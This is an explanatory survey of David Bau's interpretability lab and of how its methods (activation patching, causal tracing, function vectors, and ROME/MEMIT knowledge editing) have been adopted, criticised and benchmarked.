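# The influence of David Bau's lab on mechanistic interpretability and alignment research

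## The lab, the parts of a language model, and the patching experiment

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University who leads a research group on the inner workings of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training process chooses these numbers, not a programmer, so nobody can tell from the code why a network gives a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a network's outputs. Bau's group studies them mostly through experiments in which they change part of a trained network and measure what happens.

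The group is best known for causal tracing, a way of finding where a language model recalls a fact, and for ROME, a way of editing that fact. It also developed function vectors, which trigger a model to perform a task, and methods for erasing concepts from models. It runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service for experiments on large models. This work interests researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because studying a model's internals may reveal problems that don't show in its answers.

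### From image networks to language models

Bau worked for about two decades as a software engineer at Microsoft, Google and other firms before starting a doctorate at MIT in 2015 under Antonio Torralba. He then spent a year in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard and took his post at Northeastern in 2022. The early papers on image networks come from MIT and predate the lab, but the lab's methods developed from them. Bau's CV lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdoctoral fellows.

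In *Network Dissection*, a blog post announcing the first of those papers, Bau (2017) described the underlying problem as transparency, or how to keep "human comprehension and control" of increasingly complex systems. Eight years later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bau again gave transparency as the motive, "because we have responsibility for the systems we make". That reason applies to an image generator as much as to a chatbot that might deceive its users, and much of the early work has no direct bearing on alignment.

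In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units (artificial neurons) in an image network stand for things that people have words for. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and legs. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in the top 0.5 per cent, then measured how well those regions overlapped with the regions labelled "lamp", "leg" and so on. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but the ranking of the networks stayed stable when they changed it.

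Comparing hundreds of units with over a thousand concepts will produce some matches by chance, so a control was the more telling test. The team replaced each unit in a layer of 256 with a random blend of all 256. The blending was a rotation, which loses no information, so the network could classify images just as well from the blends. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units more than chance would explain.

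Such a match is only a correlation, so a unit may respond to trees without affecting what the network does with them. To test for causation, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, forced chosen units on or off in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, and measured how the picture changed. Objects appeared and vanished accordingly. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau's doctoral thesis collecting this work, describes a set of units for doors. Switching them on made the network draw doors of different shapes to suit the surroundings, but it drew no door in some places, such as the sky.

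The network had apparently learned rules about what belongs where, and the next step was to change a rule permanently. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated one layer of an image generator as a memory. The layer is a matrix W. Multiplying it by a vector k that represents a context (the key) gives a vector v that represents what to draw there (the value), so v ≈ Wk. Without new training data, their method makes W return a new value for one chosen key while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. In a generator of church scenes, they gave the key for tower tops the value for treetops, and the generator then drew trees growing out of the towers in every picture. One such change took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*,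 extended the method to networks that label images. One of their tests used vehicles on wooden wheels.

The work moved to text with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing and ROME. The researchers combined the two kinds of intervention, changing a language model's temporary internal states to find where it recalls a fact and then changing its stored numbers to rewrite the fact. Bau's lab has since concentrated on large language models and diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

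### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and readers need to know only a few of their parts to follow the lab's experiments. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment on models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. A transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

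At every token position the model keeps one running vector, which specialists call the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, never the other way round. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms each position separately, without looking at the others. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, slightly simplified, the running vector h at position i after layer l is

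h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is what attention contributes and m is what the MLP layer contributes. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It does this at every position, but the next word of the text comes from the last one.

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model predicts "Seattle" from the vector at "downtown", several positions after the tower's name. Only attention can carry information between those positions. At some layer, the model must therefore either move the tower's identity to the end of the prompt and look up the city there, or look up the city at the tower's position and move the result. The output doesn't show which it does, so finding out requires an experiment on the model's internal computation.

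Such experiments can change activations or weights. An activation is a vector that the model computes while processing one input, such as the running vector at "Needle" after layer 15 or the output of one attention head. Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Overwriting an activation therefore affects a single run, while changing a weight alters the model for every later input, as with the trees on the church towers.

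### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to measure its causal effect. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics, which separates the different ways a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the illness. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated parts of a language model as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. They studied sentences such as "The nurse said that", which the model tended to continue with "she", to find which neurons and attention heads transmitted the effect of the word "nurse".

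To apply the method to a fact, an experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter spoils the prompt so that the model loses the answer, either by naming a different landmark or by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens.
3. In the restored run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. Everything downstream of that point then runs as usual.

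If the model gives the right answer again in the third run, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating that run for every layer and position maps where such information is located.

Meng and colleagues calculate two effects from the probability of the right answer. The total effect is the clean probability minus the corrupted probability, which is how much the corruption lowers the probability. The indirect effect of an activation is the restored probability minus the corrupted probability, which is how much of that drop is recovered by restoring that one activation.

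The numbers in this example are invented. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring one activation, at the last token of "Space Needle" in a middle layer, raises the probability to 0.45. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, half of the total.

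Indirect effects overlap because activations lie along the same routes, and a later activation already includes the results of earlier ones. The effect at that spot therefore does not show that half of the fact is stored there. For example, if the experimenter restores the final running vector at "downtown", the probability returns to exactly 0.80, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, as it would for any fact in any transformer. A large indirect effect is informative only where the model's design does not guarantee it.

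There is also a difference between an activation that can bring an answer back and one that the model needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with logic gates. Suppose the model reaches "Seattle" only by combining two activations. Restoring just one doesn't bring the answer back, because the other is still corrupted, so the experiment misses both. The reverse experiment, which puts one corrupted activation into a clean run, finds each of them. If either activation is enough by itself, restoring finds each of them, but the reverse experiment finds neither, because the intact activation still produces the answer. Models do contain backup components of this kind, so patching in only one direction can miss components that matter.

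The choice of corruption also determines what the experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals the parts of a model that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian reveals the parts that register the language. Neither comparison detects a component that does the same thing in both runs, even if that component is important.

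Researchers also disagree on how to measure effects. Vig and colleagues used proportional changes, so their effects, such as the total effect of about 92.6 from replacing "nurse" with "man", are not comparable with the probability differences above. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. They recommend it partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. In the invented example, the corrupted probability is only 0.10, so a harmful component could lower it by at most that much.

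### Citation, adoption and safety use

The weakest form of influence on a field is citation, where another work mentions the lab's work. Adoption is stronger, and means that other people use the lab's methods or code. Safety use is the hardest to establish, because it requires that someone applies a method and that doing so changes what people know or do about a model's safety.

A citation count cannot show whether a method is used in safety work, because papers are cited for different reasons. Zhang and Nanda cite the ROME paper to re-test it, and write that they "do not treat the hypothesis as ground-truth". Heimersheim and Nanda cite it for its noise-based version of patching, which they say "has not been used much recently". Both citations raise the paper's count, though neither paper adopts its version of the method. Citation counts also miss methods that a company may use in internal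 tests without publishing, or that researchers may take with them to new jobs. Sam Marks, a former postdoctoral fellow in the lab, is now a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic. Bau has also spoken every year from 2023 to 2026 at the workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre on AI safety, and twice for the AI Safety Institute in London. These connections suggest that safety researchers are paying attention to the lab's work. To show safety use, one would need to point to a specific model and something that people learned or did about it because of the method.

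It is also hard to judge a method's adoption from papers that extend it, because its creators often write them. Bau and Torralba co-wrote the 2021 paper on editing classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how far model rewriting had spread.

Credit for much of the work is shared. Kevin Meng, then at MIT, and Bau contributed equally to the ROME paper, which they wrote with Alex Andonian, also at MIT, and Yonatan Belinkov, at the Technion in Israel. Belinkov had already co-written the 2020 study of gender bias from which the paper took its causal framework. The number of collaborators varies. Bau's *Publications* lists both *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which Bau wrote with two of the lab's doctoral students, and *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which has 21 authors. Patching also did not begin with the lab. Six of the 24 papers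 that Heimersheim and Nanda list as using some variant of it appeared before 2022.

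## Causal tracing and function vectors

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the ROME paper, applies the three runs of a patching experiment to statements of fact. The experimenter corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens only, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors overall. The experimenter then restores one running vector at a time, repeating this for every layer and position.

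### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average (the average total effect). Restoring a single vector recovered a large part of this at two places. The first was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the design of a transformer guarantees it. The second was more informative because the design doesn't require a strong effect there. It was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the running vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total.

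The researchers restored the contributions of the MLP layers and of attention separately to find which was responsible. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They then restored a running vector while keeping the later MLP layers at that token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so the clean information had been acting through the MLP layers above. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change.

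Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers take in a subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies this output to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. They used ROME to test this account.

The peak depends heavily on the noise. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with its partner's, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They reproduced the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but it no longer stood out when they swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together. Restoring several MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, also produced a sharper peak than restoring each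 layer alone and adding up the effects.

One explanation is that noise produces vectors unlike any that occurred in training, so some parts of the model stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. One attention head normally helps the model detect a repeated name, but under noise it appeared to harm performance because the noise had disrupted what it attends to. The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer without any activations being restored. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. Still, a sharp band of layers that appears under one kind of corruption and fades under another is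 weak evidence that facts are stored in that band.

### Who invented patching, and who uses it

The experiment is older than the ROME paper, which credits Vig and colleagues for its causal framework. In a separate line of work at Stanford, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) swapped activations between inputs to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two at one spot. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but inserts the activation from that spot when the input was 4, 5, 6. If the suspicion is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues attribute the swap to their own 2020 paper.

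The lab's own history of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), supports this account. Eight of the survey's 13 authors are from Northeastern. It places the first hints of the current approach in 2017 and 2018, including Bau's experiments on image generators, but credits the 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach more widely. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers and so has a stake in that judgement, but Bau also co-wrote the survey and might have claimed some of that credit himself. The lab helped to spread patching and adapted it in the ROME paper, which added the noise, the map of layers and positions for facts, and the step from locating a fact to editing it.

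The name "causal tracing" has spread more widely than the practice of adding noise. Heimersheim and Nanda list it among several names that researchers use for patching in general, and advise against it because it may also mean the version with noise. Recent tools mostly patch between two real texts. In their browser tool for non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues patch from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Its patching experiments need no invented corruption, because the training data already pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies patching to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek models, comparing the positions of a question's words with those of line breaks and other filler. Patching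 has several origins, so its adoption in these works is little evidence of how much the lab contributed.

### From single components to circuits

A map of single components doesn't show how they work together. Many researchers therefore use patching to look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. The standard example is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a circuit of attention heads.

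Testing every connection exactly takes a separate run for each one, which is too slow in large models. Researchers have developed faster approximations, called attribution patching, which use gradients (estimates of how much the output would respond to a small change) to score all the connections at once. By 2024 there were many such methods, and Mueller and colleagues objected in their survey that most studies used their own evaluations. A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a common test in *MIB*, which set four tasks and scored competing methods on the same models. Bau is one of the benchmark's 23 authors.

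To score a circuit, MIB keeps its connections and replaces everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. If m is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. MIB computes f for circuits of many sizes, and one of its two scores is the average distance of f from 1, so a perfect score is 0.

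Exact patching did surprisingly badly on this score. On the Mary and John task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a small Chinese model. In Qwen-2.5, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.72 and the best approximation scored 0.01. The exact method was so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also measures each connection alone, and the effect of removing many connections together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

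MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a particular concept inside an activation. One test uses the carried 1 in addition. The model processes "17+25=" but receives the suspected "carry" signal from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If the method has found the right signal, the model should answer 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, a method from Geiger's group that learns the signal's direction from labelled examples succeeded in 65 per cent of cases at its best layer. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent an activation as a few active features out of thousands, reached 55 per cent, and selecting from the model's raw neurons reached 58 per cent.

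The benchmark also shows how criticism of causal tracing affected the lab's own practice. It uses swapped prompts so that components take only values they would "actually realize", and it follows Zhang and Nanda in measuring logit differences. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a contest using MIB found better circuits by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contributions were unstable.

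### Do circuits explain anything in particular?

A circuit can pass MIB's test and still explain little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, from models by Google, Meta and Alibaba. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, the parts that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

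When they built circuits from single neurons, they found the opposite. Disabling a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's circuit, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. The choice of method also mattered. For the same task, two ways of approximating patching produced circuits of attention heads and MLP layers with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that a single method produced for two different tasks.

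In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six circuits shared were MLP layers, the same kind of component that Meng and colleagues found decisive for facts using causal tracing. An MLP layer may therefore matter for recalling where the Space Needle is because the model needs it for nearly everything. But Li and Subramani switched off whole components, while causal tracing restores activations at one token, and a layer's general usefulness doesn't explain why that token matters.

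A more radical doubt is that the methods would find an explanation even where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the usual statistics found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper demonstrates a similar problem with a language model with random weights, whose activations appear to predict whether film reviews are positive. That demonstration concerns correlations. For causal methods, the paper relies on other studies, which found many incompatible explanations for the same small network, and explanations even for random networks.

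This problem affects a simple causal trace less than a search for a circuit or a concept. An untrained network gives "Seattle" almost no probability, so there is no probability to remove and then restore. The risk grows with the number of candidate explanations and the freedom to fit them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a randomised version of the network. One control it lists is a random rotation of a layer's activations, which Bau and colleagues used on image networks in 2017.

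### Function vectors

The lab's second well-known result from patching concerns tasks. If a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", a large language model will usually answer "late". It has picked up the task from the examples, without any change to its weights, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, all from Northeastern, looked for the place where the model represents the task itself. Their procedure has five steps:

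1. For each task, they run the model on many prompts with correct examples and average the output of every attention head at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model can no longer tell what the task is. Then they replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. They average this rise over all tasks and prompts, which gives the head's average indirect effect, and keep the heads with the largest values. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 heads out of 448.
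4. For a given task, they add up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. They add this vector to the running vector at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the layers.

The function vector for task t is v(t) = Σ ā(t, j), summed over the selected heads j, where ā(t, j) is the average output of head j on prompts for that task.

The team collected more than 40 simple tasks and used models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including naming antonyms, capital cities and French translations. In the column for prompts without examples, the prompt contained only a word such as "early".

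| Model | No examples | No examples, with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so the figures show how often the vectors reproduce an ability the model already has. The figures also vary a good deal by task. In GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, the vector for capital cities worked 83 per cent of the time, but the one for past tenses worked only 20 per cent of the time.

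The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the opening "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x. The model produced the antonym in 0.3 per cent of cases. When they added the antonym vector, which came from bare lists of word pairs, the model did so in 67.7 per cent.

To test whether a function vector merely makes certain answers more likely, such as the names of capital cities, the team converted each vector directly into scores for the words in the vocabulary. The vector for plurals favoured plural nouns, but the one for French gave nonsense. The team then built new vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the originals. For antonyms, accuracy was 48 per cent with the original vector and 5 per cent with the new one, so most of the original's effect comes from something other than the words it favours. *Steerable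 but Not Decodable* (2026) finds a similar gap in newer models. In Mistral, the antonym vector scored 0.88 at making the model perform the task, while the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate vectors as words, scored 0.18.

Some function vectors can be combined by arithmetic, but this does not work for every task. For example, adding the vectors for "copy the last item in a list" and "name the capital of the first country", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first item", should give a vector that makes the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J, the combined vector did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted from examples of that task and 32 per cent for the model with ten examples in its prompt. The same arithmetic with French translation worked 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary examples.

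The strongest outside support for function vectors comes from a Berkeley paper, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). Researchers had long attributed in-context learning to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Yin and Steinhardt compared these with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, disabling each kind in turn by fixing the heads' outputs at their averages. Some heads scored highly on both measures, so they also ran the test with those heads left intact. In models above a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size.

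Yin and Steinhardt also explain that earlier work reached a different conclusion because it mostly measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads do matter more for that. During training, many induction heads turned into function vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. The study adopted the lab's scoring method and 37 of its tasks, and used them to revise a widely held view. But the largest model it tested is small by current standards, and its tasks are as simple as the originals.

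### Task vectors, steering vectors and prompts

In work that Todd and colleagues acknowledge as concurrent, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) described similar "task vectors", which they took from the running vector of a whole layer instead of from selected heads. Selecting heads seems to work better. When Todd and colleagues added a layer's average running vector to GPT-J on prompts without examples, accuracy reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the function vector. They used their own version of the layer method, so the comparison does not directly test Hendel's.

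A function vector is a special case of a steering vector, which is any vector added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Researchers usually make a steering vector by averaging the activations on texts that show some quality, such as honesty, and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes. Unlike the method for function vectors, this requires no search for causally important heads. Other groups, including those of Turner, Panickssery and Zou, did most of this work. The lab is connected to it through its former postdoctoral fellow Sam Marks, whose work with Max Tegmark is usually cited for the difference of averages.

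Prompting is a strong alternative to steering for controlling a model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma 2 models include given concepts in their answers, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and a low grade on any of these pulled down the total. Prompting scored best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Among the methods that change activations, only one, designed by the team, came close. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, but in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose the autoencoders' features and nearly matched a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

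Wu and colleagues did not test function vectors, which are more useful as evidence of how a model turns examples into a task than as a way to make it perform the task. A user who wants antonyms from GPT-J would do better to put ten examples in the prompt, since Todd and colleagues treated the model's success with ten examples as the upper bound.

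## Knowledge editing and concept erasure

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from causal tracing that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. To test this, they used a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to rewrite the weights of one such layer, then checked whether the model's answers changed to match the edit. Other researchers soon adopted ROME to correct models' factual knowledge.

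### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first turns the running vector at a token into a pattern of neuron activity, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory, as Bau had earlier done with a layer of an image generator. The key k is the pattern that identifies a subject, and the value v is the output that carries what the model knows about it. Changing a fact takes three steps:

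1. To find k, they run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and average the neuron pattern at the name's last token.
2. To find v, they search for an output at that token which makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower doesn't turn into something else.
3. They change W so that it returns v when it receives k.

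The third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the one W currently returns. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which directions the keys in ordinary text tend to point in. Multiplying k by C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that many other keys share. The ᵀ marks a vector written as a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. Of all the matrices that return v for k, W′ has the smallest total squared error on the stored pairs.

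Even the least possible disturbance can be large. For example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). For any key, the edit therefore adds (−1, 1) times the key's first coordinate to W's original output. The output for k becomes (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) has a first coordinate of zero, so its output stays the same. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit would also have altered the information the model retrieves about it.

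### The CounterFact results

Meng and colleagues built a dataset, CounterFact, partly to measure this kind of spillover. Its 21,919 records contain false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt. They also tested prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and counted how often the model still gave that answer the higher probability. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three results, so a low result on any one lowers it sharply.

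These results are percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Knowledge Neurons edits a few neurons that seem linked to the fact, and MEND uses a second network to predict how the weights should change.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred when reworded | Similar subjects unaffected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
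| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Most methods could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME made the change hold under rewording without spreading it to similar subjects. When the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with ROME credited Curie with the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. With MEND, the change spread to Millikan, and the model described him as a medical scientist.

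Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that had not shown up in the automatic measures.

### From one fact to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Bau and three colleagues extended it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT. This method inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several MLP layers. If K holds the new keys side by side and M holds the values they should return, the change to one layer's matrix, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it, is

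Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, to memorise new key-value pairs while preserving old ones. ROME requires W to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in the new value so that other outputs change less. In the example above, MEMIT moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway to the new value, to (0.5, 0.5). The output for the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.3, 1.1), half as far as under ROME.

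The MEMIT paper reports handling about 100 times as many edits as other methods. Mixing two kinds of facts in one batch did not hurt performance, which was close to the average for the two kinds edited separately. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT as a baseline, with the original settings for GPT-J, and reports that 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

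A subfield has grown up around these methods. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies ROME's approach to the relation in a sentence instead of its subject. *CaseEdit* (2025) edits everyday knowledge in small models and requires the change to lie in the "null space" of the knowledge to be preserved, so the change adds exactly zero for those keys, as the edit in the example did for (0, 1). AlphaEdit (2025), a prominent successor to MEMIT, uses the same condition, and the EasyEdit toolkit packages ROME and MEMIT with their rivals. These researchers run the lab's methods and build on its equations rather than only citing its papers. But most of them study editing, so their work isn't evidence that companies correct their products this way.

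### What an edit leaves unchanged

Alignment researchers took an early interest in ROME. Open Philanthropy supported the paper with an AI alignment grant, and some readers hoped that a more precise successor could change a model's goals as well as its facts. Informal tests in 2022 gave them reason to doubt this. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 placed the tower near St Peter's Basilica when the prompt named the tower, but could still place it in Paris when the prompt mentioned only that city. An edit that changed where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage" but sometimes affected "cheddar". Such results would be expected from a method that acts on keys pointing in similar directions, regardless of what the words mean.

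Cohen and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in 2023 and found that models often fail to update the facts that an edit implies. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the reverse statement, which starts from Seattle, needs a separate edit. MEMIT has the same limit. Meng and colleagues wrote that ROME is a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and "is not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". This is a fair answer to the criticism that ROME fails as a product, and the one-way edits even support their view that the model looks up facts by subject. But these failures leave little reason to hope that an editor could change what a model believes, because changing a belief would also change the facts that follow from it, and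 these edits mostly do not do that.

Repeated edits also do damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to the same copy of GPT-J. The model grew steadily less reliable on facts about similar subjects, as it had with ROME. ROME's edits always took effect until the model abruptly failed. MEMIT's edits took effect less reliably, but it lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME and was less prone to sudden collapse. The test made edits one at a time, so it doesn't show how MEMIT performs with the large batches it was designed for.

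### Does tracing show where to edit?

A separate objection concerns the link between causal tracing and editing in the ROME paper. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and at several tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers. They generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to the layer where tracing had found its strongest effect. The researchers took this as confirmation that tracing had found where facts are stored.

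Hase and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts and found that a fact's tracing result barely predicts which layer is best for editing it. The lab has accepted this finding and cites it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) as a further reason to test edits directly. That paper applies ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different design, and reports how well edits work in three different matrices at each layer.

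The two results are compatible. A strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute, so a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not whether the model stored it there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. If so, there may be no single best layer for tracing to find. The general picture of facts stored in middle layers would still hold, but tracing a particular fact would not help an editor choose among those layers.

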